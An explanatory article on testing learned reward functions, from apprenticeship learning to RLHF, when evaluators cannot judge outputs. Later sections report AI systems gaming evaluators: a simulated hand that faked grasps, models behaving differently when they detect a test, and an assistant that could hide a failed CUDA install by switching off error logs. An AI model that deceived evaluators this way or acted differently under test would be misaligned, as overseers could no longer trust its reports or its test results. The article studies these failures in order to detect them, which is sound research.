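# Testing learned rewards by behaviour when evaluators cannot judge the outputs

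## Reward learning and the two ways to test it

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods for training a system when nobody can write a formula for what it should achieve. Developers collect evidence of what people want, usually demonstrations of a task or judgments about which of two attempts is better. A program uses this evidence to infer a rule for scoring behaviour, and further training pushes the system towards behaviour that scores well. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe one version as the central method for fine-tuning the strongest language models.

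The inferred rule can be wrong. Engineers who taught robots this way mostly discovered this by watching the robot, which works as long as the people watching can tell a good result from a bad one. Anyone can see whether the cups a robot arm has stacked are still standing, but checking a language model's summary of a 300-page report requires reading and understanding the report.

### Rewards, policies and regret

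At each step in reinforcement learning, a system is in some state (where the arm and the cups are), takes an action and receives a number. The reward function is the rule that produces the number. The policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. For the summarising model, the policy is the model itself, and each action adds a fragment of text.

The return adds up the rewards from one run, usually with a discount on later ones: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. If the arm earns 1 for each step in which it sets a cup safely on the stack and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9 and three steps, then placing a cup at every step gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Fumbling the second cup reduces the return to 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81. Because cups sometimes slip, the same policy can get different returns on different runs, so researchers compare policies by their average, or expected,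 return.

Regret is the expected return of the best possible policy minus that of the policy in use. If the best possible expected return is 2.71, an arm that always fumbles the second cup has a regret of 0.90. Regret depends on the reward function used to compute it. The one that matters is the true reward, R*, which captures what people want. An arm can have zero regret under the reward it learned but high regret under R*.

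In games, the score serves as R*, but most work has no built-in reward function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives ordering food, answering emails and running a business as examples. According to *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), even pushing a peg into a hole using camera images usually requires a learned reward function.

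### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the behaviour of someone presumed to be good at a task and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be optimal. The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell (2000) called degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is that a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes all policies equally good. Similarly, if a person demonstrates stacking with cups that all happen to be blue, the demonstrations fit "put blue things on blue things" just as well as "build a tall stack".

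Ng and Russell addressed this ambiguity with a rule of thumb, preferring the reward function that most sharply separates the demonstrated policy from the alternatives. Later methods keep a probability distribution over the candidate reward functions, or assume as little as possible beyond what the demonstrations show. Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ambiguity need not reduce performance, because a policy can come close to the expert's performance even if the algorithm never recovers the expert's reward.

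IRL needs somebody who can do the task. People struggle to demonstrate for a machine with many joints and a shape unlike their own, but they can often recognise the behaviour they want when they see it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built on that. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one (or called it a tie, or declined to compare). The learned reward then had to predict the choices. If it gives clip A a total of a and clip B a total of b, the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

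P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

If the totals are equal, the predicted split is even, and if A leads by one point, A is predicted to win about 73% of the time. The program adjusts the reward function until these predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, while a policy trains on the current version. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, without anyone writing a formula for a backflip.

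Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it carries over to text almost unchanged. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers saw a post and chose the better of two summaries. A language model with an extra output learned to predict their choices. A learned reward that scores a language model's outputs is called a reward model. A second model, the policy, then learned to write summaries with high scores. Each finished summary gets one reward, with no discount, so reward and return are the same. The training also subtracted a penalty for differing from the original model, partly to keep the policy from writing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

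Leike and colleagues divide the problem into learning *what* to achieve and learning *how* to achieve it. This division gives two places to test.

### Two kinds of test

The policy-performance test evaluates a learned reward by training a policy on it and judging how that policy behaves. It requires a training algorithm, an environment or a set of documents to try the policy on, and some way of judging behaviour. The result is a score for the policy, which can be a return, a success rate, or the share of outputs that people prefer. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method, where a rollout is one recorded run of a policy.

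Christiano and colleagues tested learned rewards by behaviour in two ways. On standard robotics benchmarks, they hid the real reward from the learner and then measured how much of it the policy earned. With 700 human comparisons, the policies nearly matched ones trained on the real reward. The backflip had no real reward to measure, so a person watched and judged the behaviour. Work on language models mostly has to rely on human judgement too. In the Reddit experiments, labellers preferred summaries from a small model trained on feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

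The rollout test judges the policy, though, which depends on both the reward and the training run. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) points out that when rollouts go badly, it is often unclear which of the two failed. A good rollout can mislead as well. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, adapted here to cups. The owner wants the cups stacked, would settle for cups left on the table, and hates finding them on the floor. The learned reward also ranks stacking first, but it ranks the floor above the table. As long as stacking is possible, the arm stacks the cups and the test reveals no problem. If the cups can't be stacked, the arm sweeps them onto the floor.

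A reward-fidelity test would catch that one, because it examines the ranking directly rather than through a policy trained on it. The test compares the learned reward with a standard, and the kind of standard determines the kind of result. A reference reward (whatever reward function stands in for the true one) gives a distance. A set of outputs labelled by which is better gives a percentage of agreement. An inspector's view of what the score ought to respond to gives a description of what drives the score.

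*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the direct test, measuring how similarly the learned and the true reward rank a set of runs. It does so partly because training policies in its environments was resource-intensive, and partly because the comparison covers every run in the set, whereas a trained policy shows only the runs the reward ranks highest. Stiennon and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same system. Their larger reward model had never trained on news articles, but on them it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with one another (66.9%). The direct test also showed that the model was biased towards longer summaries. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

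All these percentages measure agreement with labellers. For a Reddit post that is probably close enough to quality, since anyone can read the post.

### Four ways an output can be hard to check

Leike and colleagues base their programme on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. This assumption holds for cups but can fail for other outputs, for reasons different enough to consider separately.

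Sometimes the evaluator has too little time. The reader of the 300-page report may know the subject well but not have two days to spare. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) report that if a person must read the whole book to produce or judge one summary, each data point costs more than 50 times as much as it does with their method, which breaks the book into passages. A system can also work faster than its reviewer can follow, a problem that *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of autonomous language-model systems, lists alongside lack of expertise.

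Evaluators may also lack expertise, and giving them more time does little to fix that. A layperson could read every page of a report on reinsurance and still approve a summary that gets the main finding backwards. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies the same problem in software, where users want a program built but cannot reliably verify the result. Hiring a specialist does not always solve the problem. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) considers questions in finance and medicine that no single specialist can answer, although each may be able to rule out some answers.

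An evaluator with plenty of time and skill may still lack access to the relevant facts. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object by judging flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to place itself between the viewers and the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it. Christiano and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem. The standard robotics rewards penalise large torques, which evaluators cannot see in a video clip, so the researchers removed the penalty. An evaluator who judges the summary without ever having seen the report is in the same position.

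Finally, there may be no human who can judge the output, however much time, training and access they have. This can happen even in ordinary research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether another is scheming (covertly working against its overseers). Experts are likely to disagree about such questions, and splitting them into smaller questions leaves some that are just as contested.

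These distinctions are less clear in real cases. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking machine-written summaries of short passages missed more than half of the critical errors, even though they had the passages in front of them and no time limit.

An experimenter can take away an evaluator's time, expertise or access, then use an answer key or somebody without that handicap to check how often the evaluator was right. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed such a design from a proposal that Ajeya Cotra had called sandwiching, because the model's ability sits between that of the non-experts who supervise it and that of the experts who check the outcome. To remove time, they gave people five minutes to answer questions on stories of about 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to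 read. To remove expertise, they used specialist exam questions. Despite the handicap, one participant in each group of five did far better unaided than the rest (84% against 57% on the exams, 89% against 49% on the stories), and the researchers left both out of the results.

Access is the easiest to remove. In some experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the models arguing for an answer could read the source article and the judge could not. In others there was no article, and the judge was a weaker model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, withheld no text from their human judges either. They recruited non-experts and asked them about little-known scientific and technical developments. Before getting any help, the judges in the main debate experiment picked the true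 statement out of two 41.3% of the time. This is worse than guessing, but the experiment was designed so that about half of them started from a false belief about the topic.

This method cannot be used on outputs that no human can judge, because nobody can check the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues hope that a technique that works without expert help, on tasks where experts can confirm that it worked, will also work where no experts exist. A handicap experiment cannot test this extrapolation directly.

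### The dispute

One side holds that the policy-performance test fails once evaluators cannot tell success from the appearance of success. Casper and colleagues stress that reward models learn what people approve of. A policy can exploit any difference between that and what is good. For example, evaluators who cannot check a summary against the book will approve one that reads well but misreports a chapter. This side would therefore test the reward itself instead of relying on behaviour.

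The other side replies that a reward-fidelity test needs a standard of correctness, which comes from the same evaluators. Gleave and colleagues concede that a learned reward can rarely be compared with the true reward outside benchmarks. Someone has to supply the reference reward, label the comparisons, or decide which features of a summary should count, and an evaluator who missed the mistake about chapter nine can miss it again while doing any of these.

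## Testing a learned reward by the behaviour it produces

In robotics, judging a learned reward by the resulting behaviour had a theoretical basis. The version of apprenticeship learning that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004 comes with a mathematical guarantee of good behaviour, and the reward function is only a means of getting there. Their main example was highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane and the nuisance of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but doubted that they could write down how much each of these should count. Engineers with the same problem usually adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right, so they were already testing rewards by behaviour before they learned them from data.

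### How apprenticeship learning works

The method starts with a list of features, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state. One driving feature might be 1 whenever the car is in the right lane, and another might be 1 during a collision. If φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of them:

R*(s) = w* · φ(s).

The designer knows the features but not the weights w*. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which fixes the scale.

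A policy's feature expectations are the average totals of each feature over a run, with the usual discount on later steps:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected return is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w* · μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore have the same expected return, whatever the weights are. Averaging over the demonstrations gives the expert's feature expectations, μ_E.

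The algorithm then looks for a policy that matches them:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights (a list of length at most 1) under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, t.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use those weights as the reward, train the best policy for them, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

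Suppose the first policy keeps hitting other cars. The weights that best separate it from the expert will penalise collisions, and a policy trained on them might avoid collisions by driving on the grass. The next weights will then penalise leaving the road as well. The search ends when no choice of weights gives the expert a lead of more than ε over every policy in the collection. Abbeel and Ng prove that this takes at most on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) rounds, where k is the number of features, and this bound does not depend on the number of states.

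At that point, for any weights, at least one policy in the collection comes within ε of the expert. Which one does depends on the true weights, which nobody knows. Abbeel and Ng offer two solutions. The designer can examine the policies and pick one that behaves acceptably, and a refinement limits the number to examine to k + 1. Alternatively, the program can mix the policies by drawing one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the mixture's feature expectations within ε of the expert's.

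### Why the reward need not be right

The guarantee for the mixed policy, π̃, takes one line:

|w* · μ(π̃) − w* · μ_E| = |w* · (μ(π̃) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ × ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε.

The left-hand side is the difference between the two expected returns under the true reward. The first inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) holds because the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because the weight vector has length at most 1 and the algorithm has brought the feature expectations within ε of each other.

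For example, suppose the two features are time in the right lane and time in collisions, rescaled to shares of the drive. The expert's shares are 60% and 0%, and the learned policy's are 57% and 4%. The distance between (0.60, 0) and (0.57, 0.04) is 0.05, so the learned policy can score at most 0.05 below the expert for any permitted weights. If the true weights are 0.3 for the right lane and −0.7 for collisions, the expert scores 0.18 and the learned policy 0.143, a loss of 0.037.

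This argument doesn't depend on an estimate of w*, so the guarantee holds whether or not the algorithm recovers the expert's reward. The mixed policy may not correspond to a single learned reward, since its component policies were trained on different reward weights.

The guarantee has limits. If the expert cares about something the features leave out, the possible loss grows with the size of the omission. Feature expectations are also averages over runs in one environment, so a match on one road network does not imply a match on another. Finally, the guarantee compares the system with the expert rather than with the best possible policy, so a system that matches a bad driver gets a return as low as that driver's.

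### Grids, cars and helicopters

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions. A few regions carried a reward. Moves failed 30% of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. They had generated the reward themselves and hidden it from the learner, so they could calculate exactly how much reward each policy earned. After only a few demonstrations, the method came close to the expert's return. A program that copied the expert's action in states it had seen, and acted randomly elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations.

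The driving experiment had no true reward to calculate. One author drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately terrible. In the "nasty" style, the aim was to hit as many cars as possible. For each style, the researchers ran the algorithm for 30 rounds, chose a policy by inspection and judged that it reproduced the style. They also compared the policy's feature expectations with the demonstrator's. For the nasty style, the demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the policy 13.3%. Their lane use matched less closely, as the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the policy 32%.

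Abbeel and Ng thought the learned weights generally made intuitive sense, although their theory gave no guarantees about them. A small oddity in another driving style illustrates why. The demonstrator stayed in the middle lane and ignored all other cars, yet the weights behind the chosen policy gave a slight positive reward for collisions (0.009, against 0.81 for being in the middle lane). This reward did not show in the policy's behaviour, as the policy stayed in the middle lane all the time, like the demonstrator, and collided slightly less often than the demonstrator did.

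Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, applied the approach to a radio-controlled helicopter about 1.4 metres long, flown outdoors. Their reward function had 24 features, including squared errors in position and velocity and a penalty for abrupt changes in the controls. They recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm on it, but flying with the intermediate weights it produced was often unsafe. So they applied the algorithm's idea by hand, looking for the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot and raising or lowering the weights on those features.

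For the forward flip, about an hour of hand-tuning produced a controller that could flip indefinitely in simulation, but the real helicopter oscillated. The pilot's flips had no such oscillation, so the team used this difference to repair the reward, increasing its penalty for abrupt control changes. The new controller became the final one.

Abbeel and colleagues judged success by how the helicopter flew, whether or not the 24 weights matched anything in the pilot's head. The helicopter had to complete the manoeuvres, and it repeated flips and rolls without pausing to recover in between. Sensors also tracked it through twelve circuits of the tail-in funnel, a fast sideways circle with the tail pointing at the centre. Its typical (root-mean-square) error was 1.5 metres in position and 15 degrees in heading. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can keep up this accuracy for one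 or two circuits at most.

### Conditions for an adequate test

Watching worked here because several conditions held, and they are easy to take for granted.

The important outcomes were visible for the helicopter and the simulated car. A spectator who has never flown a helicopter can tell that a flip failed when the helicopter loses control and falls, and can also see when a simulated car hits other cars. The simulated hand was harder to judge by watching, because it appeared to its viewers to be grasping an object when it was not.

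The criterion of success was also independent of the data that trained the reward. In the grid, it was a reward hidden from the learner. For the helicopter, it was a completed flip or a circle in the air. The position error was also a term in the helicopter's reward, but changing its weight would not change what the sensors recorded on a given flight. The driving test was less independent because the published comparison used the same feature expectations that the algorithm was trying to match, so agreement mostly showed that the search had succeeded. The independent evidence was that people could recognise the driving style by watching the car.

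The team could also repeat flights. Luck could explain one successful flip but would not easily explain a dozen circuits within a metre or two of the target. After a failure, the team could change one thing and fly again.

Finally, the helicopter was tested in conditions like those in which it would be used. It would perform the manoeuvres it had practised, with the same hardware and in similar air. Its controller worked from position, orientation, speed and past control inputs, which do not distinguish a test flight from a display.

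A language model summarising 300-page reports can violate all of these conditions. Readers of a summary can't see what it left out. The people who score the summary may be the same people whose comparisons trained the reward model, or may overlook the same errors. Generating another summary is quick, but judging it carefully requires another reading of a report. Users will also bring documents and requests unlike anything the testers tried.

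### What a correct verdict on behaviour can miss

Even an evaluator who judges every run correctly can draw the wrong conclusion about the reward. Gleave and colleagues distinguish two such errors.

In a false negative, the learned reward matches what the user wants, but the training algorithm fails to find a policy that does well on it. The helicopter project came close to an example. For flips and rolls, the first attempt at optimisation did not converge, because the target path was too far from anything the helicopter could physically fly. Abbeel and colleagues kept the reward and changed the optimisation, starting from an artificial model of the physics in which control was trivial and gradually changing it into the realistic one. Anyone who had judged the reward by the first attempt might have rejected it.

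On a benchmark, a control experiment that trains the same algorithm on the true reward can separate the two explanations. If the algorithm still fails, it is probably at fault. Outside benchmarks, this control is usually impossible because there is no true reward to train on.

False positives are more worrying because nobody looks for the cause of a success. One example is the cup-stacking arm whose reward ranked the floor above the table.

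An evaluator who approved of that arm's stacking was right, since the arm did reach the best outcome, but this only shows which outcome the reward ranks first. With three outcomes there are six possible rankings (ignoring ties), and two of them put stacking first. With ten outcomes, 362,880 rankings put stacking first, and a policy that always reaches the top-ranked outcome looks the same under all of them, even though only one is the user's ranking.

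An obvious remedy is to rerun the test with stacking made impossible. This works if the tester thinks of it, which isn't hard with only three outcomes. But in a larger environment, the tester has to guess which options will disappear and which new ones will appear. Gleave and colleagues point out that, in general, the rollout method can measure regret only in the environment where the test takes place. They propose measuring the distance between reward functions directly instead.

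### Training a second policy on the same reward

A reward can also fail in an unchanged environment when a different policy trains on it. In the comparison-based method of Christiano and colleagues, the reward and the policy are trained together, and the policy supplies the clips for comparison. Researchers usually report how well that policy performs at the end of training. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) calls this policy the sampler and examines whether the finished reward can train other policies.

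They froze the learned reward, trained a new policy (the relearner) on it from a random start, and measured how much true reward each policy earned. A program made the comparisons by applying the true reward, with the amount of randomness that the standard choice formula implies, so human misjudgment cannot explain the results.

In one experiment, McKinney and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot rewarded for forward speed and penalized for effort. Every run used 2,000 comparisons, but they varied how many steps the sampler trained for while the reward was being learned, up to 8 million in total. For each number of steps, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. More steps produced better samplers but worse relearners, so ranking the step counts by sampler performance would have reversed their order for training new policies.

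McKinney and colleagues suggest that the clips are the cause. A well-practised sampler mostly runs fast, so nearly all the comparisons are between good runs. The reward is therefore trained on little data about bad movement or the transition from bad to good. A new policy starts out moving badly, where the reward is least reliable. The clips from a low-budget run support this hypothesis, because they covered the range from poor to good much more evenly.

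A second experiment showed the mechanism more directly. The agent moved in a 20-by-20 grid, split by a wall with a narrow gap, and earned reward for staying in the inside half. Samplers mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside, and the neural network's reward there was close to arbitrary. Sometimes it gave an outside cell a higher value than any inside cell. The sampler could do well without encountering this error, but the relearner, a near-optimal policy that the researchers computed for the frozen reward, went to the overvalued cell. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero.

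Averaging five separately trained reward networks removed these failures. The accidental peaks were lower in the average, and every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' performance hardly changed, so testing only the samplers would not have shown that the averaged reward was far more reliable for training a new policy.

It is unclear how far this generalises. In a smaller 10-by-10 grid, extra sampler training did not hurt the relearners, although it eventually increased the measured distance between the learned reward and the true one. McKinney and colleagues also caution that their true rewards were simple, and that relearning failures in more complex tasks may have other causes. They mention one earlier case, in which Ibarz and colleagues froze rewards learned for Atari games and trained new policies on them.

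McKinney and colleagues accept that a developer who needs only a passable policy in exactly the training environment could keep the working sampler and discard the reward. But they object that such a method has learned a policy rather than a reward, so the developer has no reliable reward to train with when a better training algorithm or a different kind of model becomes available.

Retraining is a policy-performance test, so these failures support more behavioural testing as much as they count against relying on it. But the relearner also needs an evaluator, and here its scores came from the true reward.

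### When the policy can recognise the test

Blocking the favourite outcome or training a second policy gives the evaluator more chances to see an error. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) considers systems for which more trials of the same kind would not help, because their behaviour depends on signs that they are being tested.

Santos-Grueiro uses a hypothesis θ to represent what a system is disposed to do in all circumstances. A hypothesis can be a reward function, a preference ordering or a set of rules. Each one produces a policy π_θ(a | h, z), which gives the probability that the system takes action a, given a history h of inputs and responses and some extra information z. A system is evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on information that is statistically associated with testing. A system that has overfitted to the formatting of test prompts therefore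 qualifies, even if it has no suspicion or intent.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour on only a finite set of histories, H_E.
- The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on z.
- At least two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, produce the same behaviour on H_E and different behaviour elsewhere.

It follows that no behavioural test restricted to H_E can distinguish θ from θ′. The probability that a test produces a particular exchange depends on the evaluator's inputs, the clues z that the test provides, and the system's probability of each response. The first two are the same under both hypotheses because the test is the same, and the third is the same by assumption. Every possible transcript therefore has the same probability under θ and θ′, as does any score calculated from transcripts, so no rule for interpreting the results can do better than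 chance.

The proof is short because most of the conclusion follows directly from the third assumption. As the cup-stacking example showed, tests cannot distinguish two systems that behave the same on every tested input and differ elsewhere, whether or not the systems respond to clues. Evaluation awareness makes this problem harder to escape. Normally, a tester can hope that behaviour on a large and varied sample of inputs carries over to similar inputs. But if behaviour depends on a clue that is present in every test, adding more tests of the same kind won't show how the system behaves without the clue.

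Santos-Grueiro also derives a bound on how much behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let I be the information, in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), that the system's observations give about whether it is being tested or used, assuming the two are equally likely. The difference between the two distributions of actions is then at most √(2I). If I is 0.005, the bound is 0.1, so the system can give any particular kind of answer at most 10 percentage points more often in one situation than in the other. If I is zero, the behaviour must be identical. The bound quantifies the condition that use should resemble the test. A language model reads the whole prompt, so it can have much more information about which situation it is in than the helicopter controller had.

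A simulation by Santos-Grueiro illustrates how large the gap can get. An agent must cross a grid with deadly lava tiles and a bridge. The bridge always has guardrails in testing, but only half the time in deployment. One agent always avoids lava. A second takes the safe path when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test runs each, they failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time respectively, a difference well within chance. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%. Santos-Grueiro wrote the second agent's rule by hand, so the simulation illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often training would produce it.

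The language-model demonstration is broadly similar. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small openly available model, on about 1,500 examples. The model was trained to respond to the same request with a label meaning "refuse" when an opening instruction indicated an evaluation, and "comply" when it indicated deployment. On new requests with the original opening instructions, it chose the intended label every time. An evaluator who always used the evaluation wording would have seen the model refuse every request.

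The behaviour was brittle. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the opening instructions but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%). Two thirds of the outputs contained no valid label. Of the 1,440 cases that indicated deployment, one produced "comply" and 501 produced "refuse". So the model had tied its behaviour to a particular wording rather than to a general notion of being tested. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that good results under standard test conditions provide little information about nearby conditions. It also suggests an easy check, since rewording the instructions was enough to expose a problem.

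Santos-Grueiro answers the objection that training favours simpler solutions by noting that the model learned a test-dependent policy through ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset, with no special objective. But the dataset spelled out that policy example by example, so the result shows only that a current model can easily learn one when taught it directly. How much this supports the wider worry depends on whether training on a learned reward would produce such a policy without those examples, which the experiment does not test. The labels are also only symbols and do not correspond to actual harmful or helpful answers.

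Santos-Grueiro similarly limits the claim. The theorem is conditional and could fail for systems too simple to make their behaviour depend on context. Good behaviour in a test is not a sign of deception. Behavioural tests remain indispensable for finding failures and measuring performance within the conditions they cover, but a pass does not prove what the system would do in all conditions. Santos-Grueiro recommends examining the model's internal computations alongside its outputs to narrow the possibilities further, but grants that the tools for this cannot yet support firm guarantees.

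## How an evaluator's mistakes enter both training and testing

The cup-stacking arm passed its test without anyone making a mistake, because the stacking that people saw was good. When outputs are hard to check, evaluators also approve bad work. Developers often use human judgments twice, first to train the reward and later to test the policy trained on it. A mistake that raises a policy's score in training then tends to raise its score in the test too.

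### Approval as quality plus error

Take a language model that answers factual questions, and evaluators who approve or reject each answer. Let Q be the share of answers that are correct and A the share that evaluators approve. Call the difference between the two E, the evaluators' net error. Then

A = Q + E.

This is true by definition for any model and any evaluators. E is positive when the wrong answers that evaluators approve outnumber the correct answers they reject, and negative when there are fewer of them.

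A reward model trained on the verdicts learns to predict approval. Correctness helps to predict it, as far as evaluators can recognise correctness, but so does a confident tone if evaluators trust confident answers. The reward model therefore scores both, and training pushes the policy towards outputs for which the sum is high. If similar evaluators then test the new policy, they measure the same sum again. Writing Δ for the change from the old policy to the new one,

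ΔA = ΔQ + ΔE.

The verdicts reveal only ΔA, not how much of it is quality and how much is error, because every split with the same total gives the same approval rate.

Suppose evaluators approve 90% of correct answers, 40% of plainly wrong answers and 70% of persuasive wrong answers. A model that is right half the time and plainly wrong otherwise gets 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% approval. If training makes its wrong answers persuasive, approval rises to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%. If training instead makes it right 80% of the time and its remaining answers stay plainly wrong, approval is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, which is also 80%.

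| Model | Correct (Q) | Approved (A) | Net error (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 65% | +15 points |
| Same accuracy, persuasive errors | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| Higher accuracy, plain errors | 80% | 80% | 0 |

Approval rises by 15 points either way. For the persuasive model, all 15 points are error. For the accurate model, quality rises by 30 points while net error falls by 15. (Its net error of zero doesn't mean that every verdict was right. Evaluators wrongly approved 8% of all its answers and wrongly rejected another 8%.)

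Collecting more verdicts would only measure the 80% approval rate more precisely. Correcting for evaluators' known mistakes can also fail. Suppose the developer checked the original model's answers against a key and found that evaluators approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Then A = 0.4 + 0.5Q, where A is the approval rate and Q is the fraction of answers that are correct, so an approval rate of 80% implies that 80% of the answers are correct. That estimate is right for the accurate model but 30 points too high for the persuasive one, because training changed the error rate that the correction relied on.

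The same figures show that training rewards both correctness and persuasiveness. Correcting a plainly wrong answer raises its chance of approval by 50 percentage points, and making it persuasive raises it by 30. Correct answers still do best, so a model that could always find them would give them. But a model that can't work out the answer can only gain approval by being more persuasive, and once a wrong answer is persuasive, correcting it adds only another 20 points.

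Evaluators can also undervalue good work. Casper and colleagues give an example in which an action is worth 10, but evaluators overlook its value 60% of the time and count it as worthless. When they compare it with an action they always recognise as worth 1, it loses 60% of the time, so the comparisons favour the worse action.

Evaluator error is different from a reward model's failure to predict evaluators. A policy can learn to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly but that no person would approve. Casper and colleagues note that language models often write nonsense when trained without a penalty for straying from the original model. People reading the outputs will reject the nonsense, so a policy-performance test catches this failure. The test doesn't catch answers that fool the reader, and even a reward model that predicted approval perfectly would reward those.

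### The robot hand that seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the comparison method behind the one-legged robot's backflip, describes the simulated hand that fooled its viewers. The hand gained approval by moving between the camera and the object, without getting any better at grasping.

The evaluators had been unable to tell how far away the hand was, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge. This fix depended on somebody noticing that the grasps were fake. Anyone who tested the finished policy from the original camera angle could have approved it for the same reason the evaluators did during training. A simulator offers another way to check, since it must have the positions of the hand and the object to draw the scene.

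OpenAI cautions that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviour looks correct. Even in robotics, evaluators could not always see whether a robot had succeeded. The method produced a real backflip, but it also produced a grasp that only looked real, because a flat image shows whether a robot has landed upright but not how far away its hand is.

### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

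*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a more general version of the problem, in which the policy has access to the whole situation and the evaluator sees only part of it, such as a log file. The evaluator forms a belief about which runs could have produced the log and judges by the average return of those runs. Standard RLHF leaves out this step and treats the verdict as a judgment of what actually happened. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given run always produces the same log, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons will learn the observed return, which is the return the evaluator believes the run had.

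For a single run, the overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the observed return exceeds the true one, or zero if it does not. The underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it falls short, or zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻,

where J is the policy's expected true return and J_obs its expected observed return. This is the formula for approval again, with the net error split into its two directions.

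The two directions correspond to two failures, both defined by comparison with the policy that is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher E⁺ and a higher observed return than the best policy, so evaluators overrate it more and it looks better.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower E⁻ and a lower true return than the best policy, so it avoids being underrated at a real cost.

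Neither definition requires the system to intend anything. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

Their main theorem says that if RLHF selects a suboptimal policy, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the selected policy must show at least one of these failures. The selected policy has a higher J_obs but a lower J than the truly best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states the same result as a lower bound, with the inferior policy's advantage in evaluation error at least as large as its loss of true return.

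In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software while the evaluator reads the log. The assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card, which earns a reward of 1, and can now try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with error messages switched off. A failure then leaves no trace in the log, but subtracts 1 more because the user dislikes concealment. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried.

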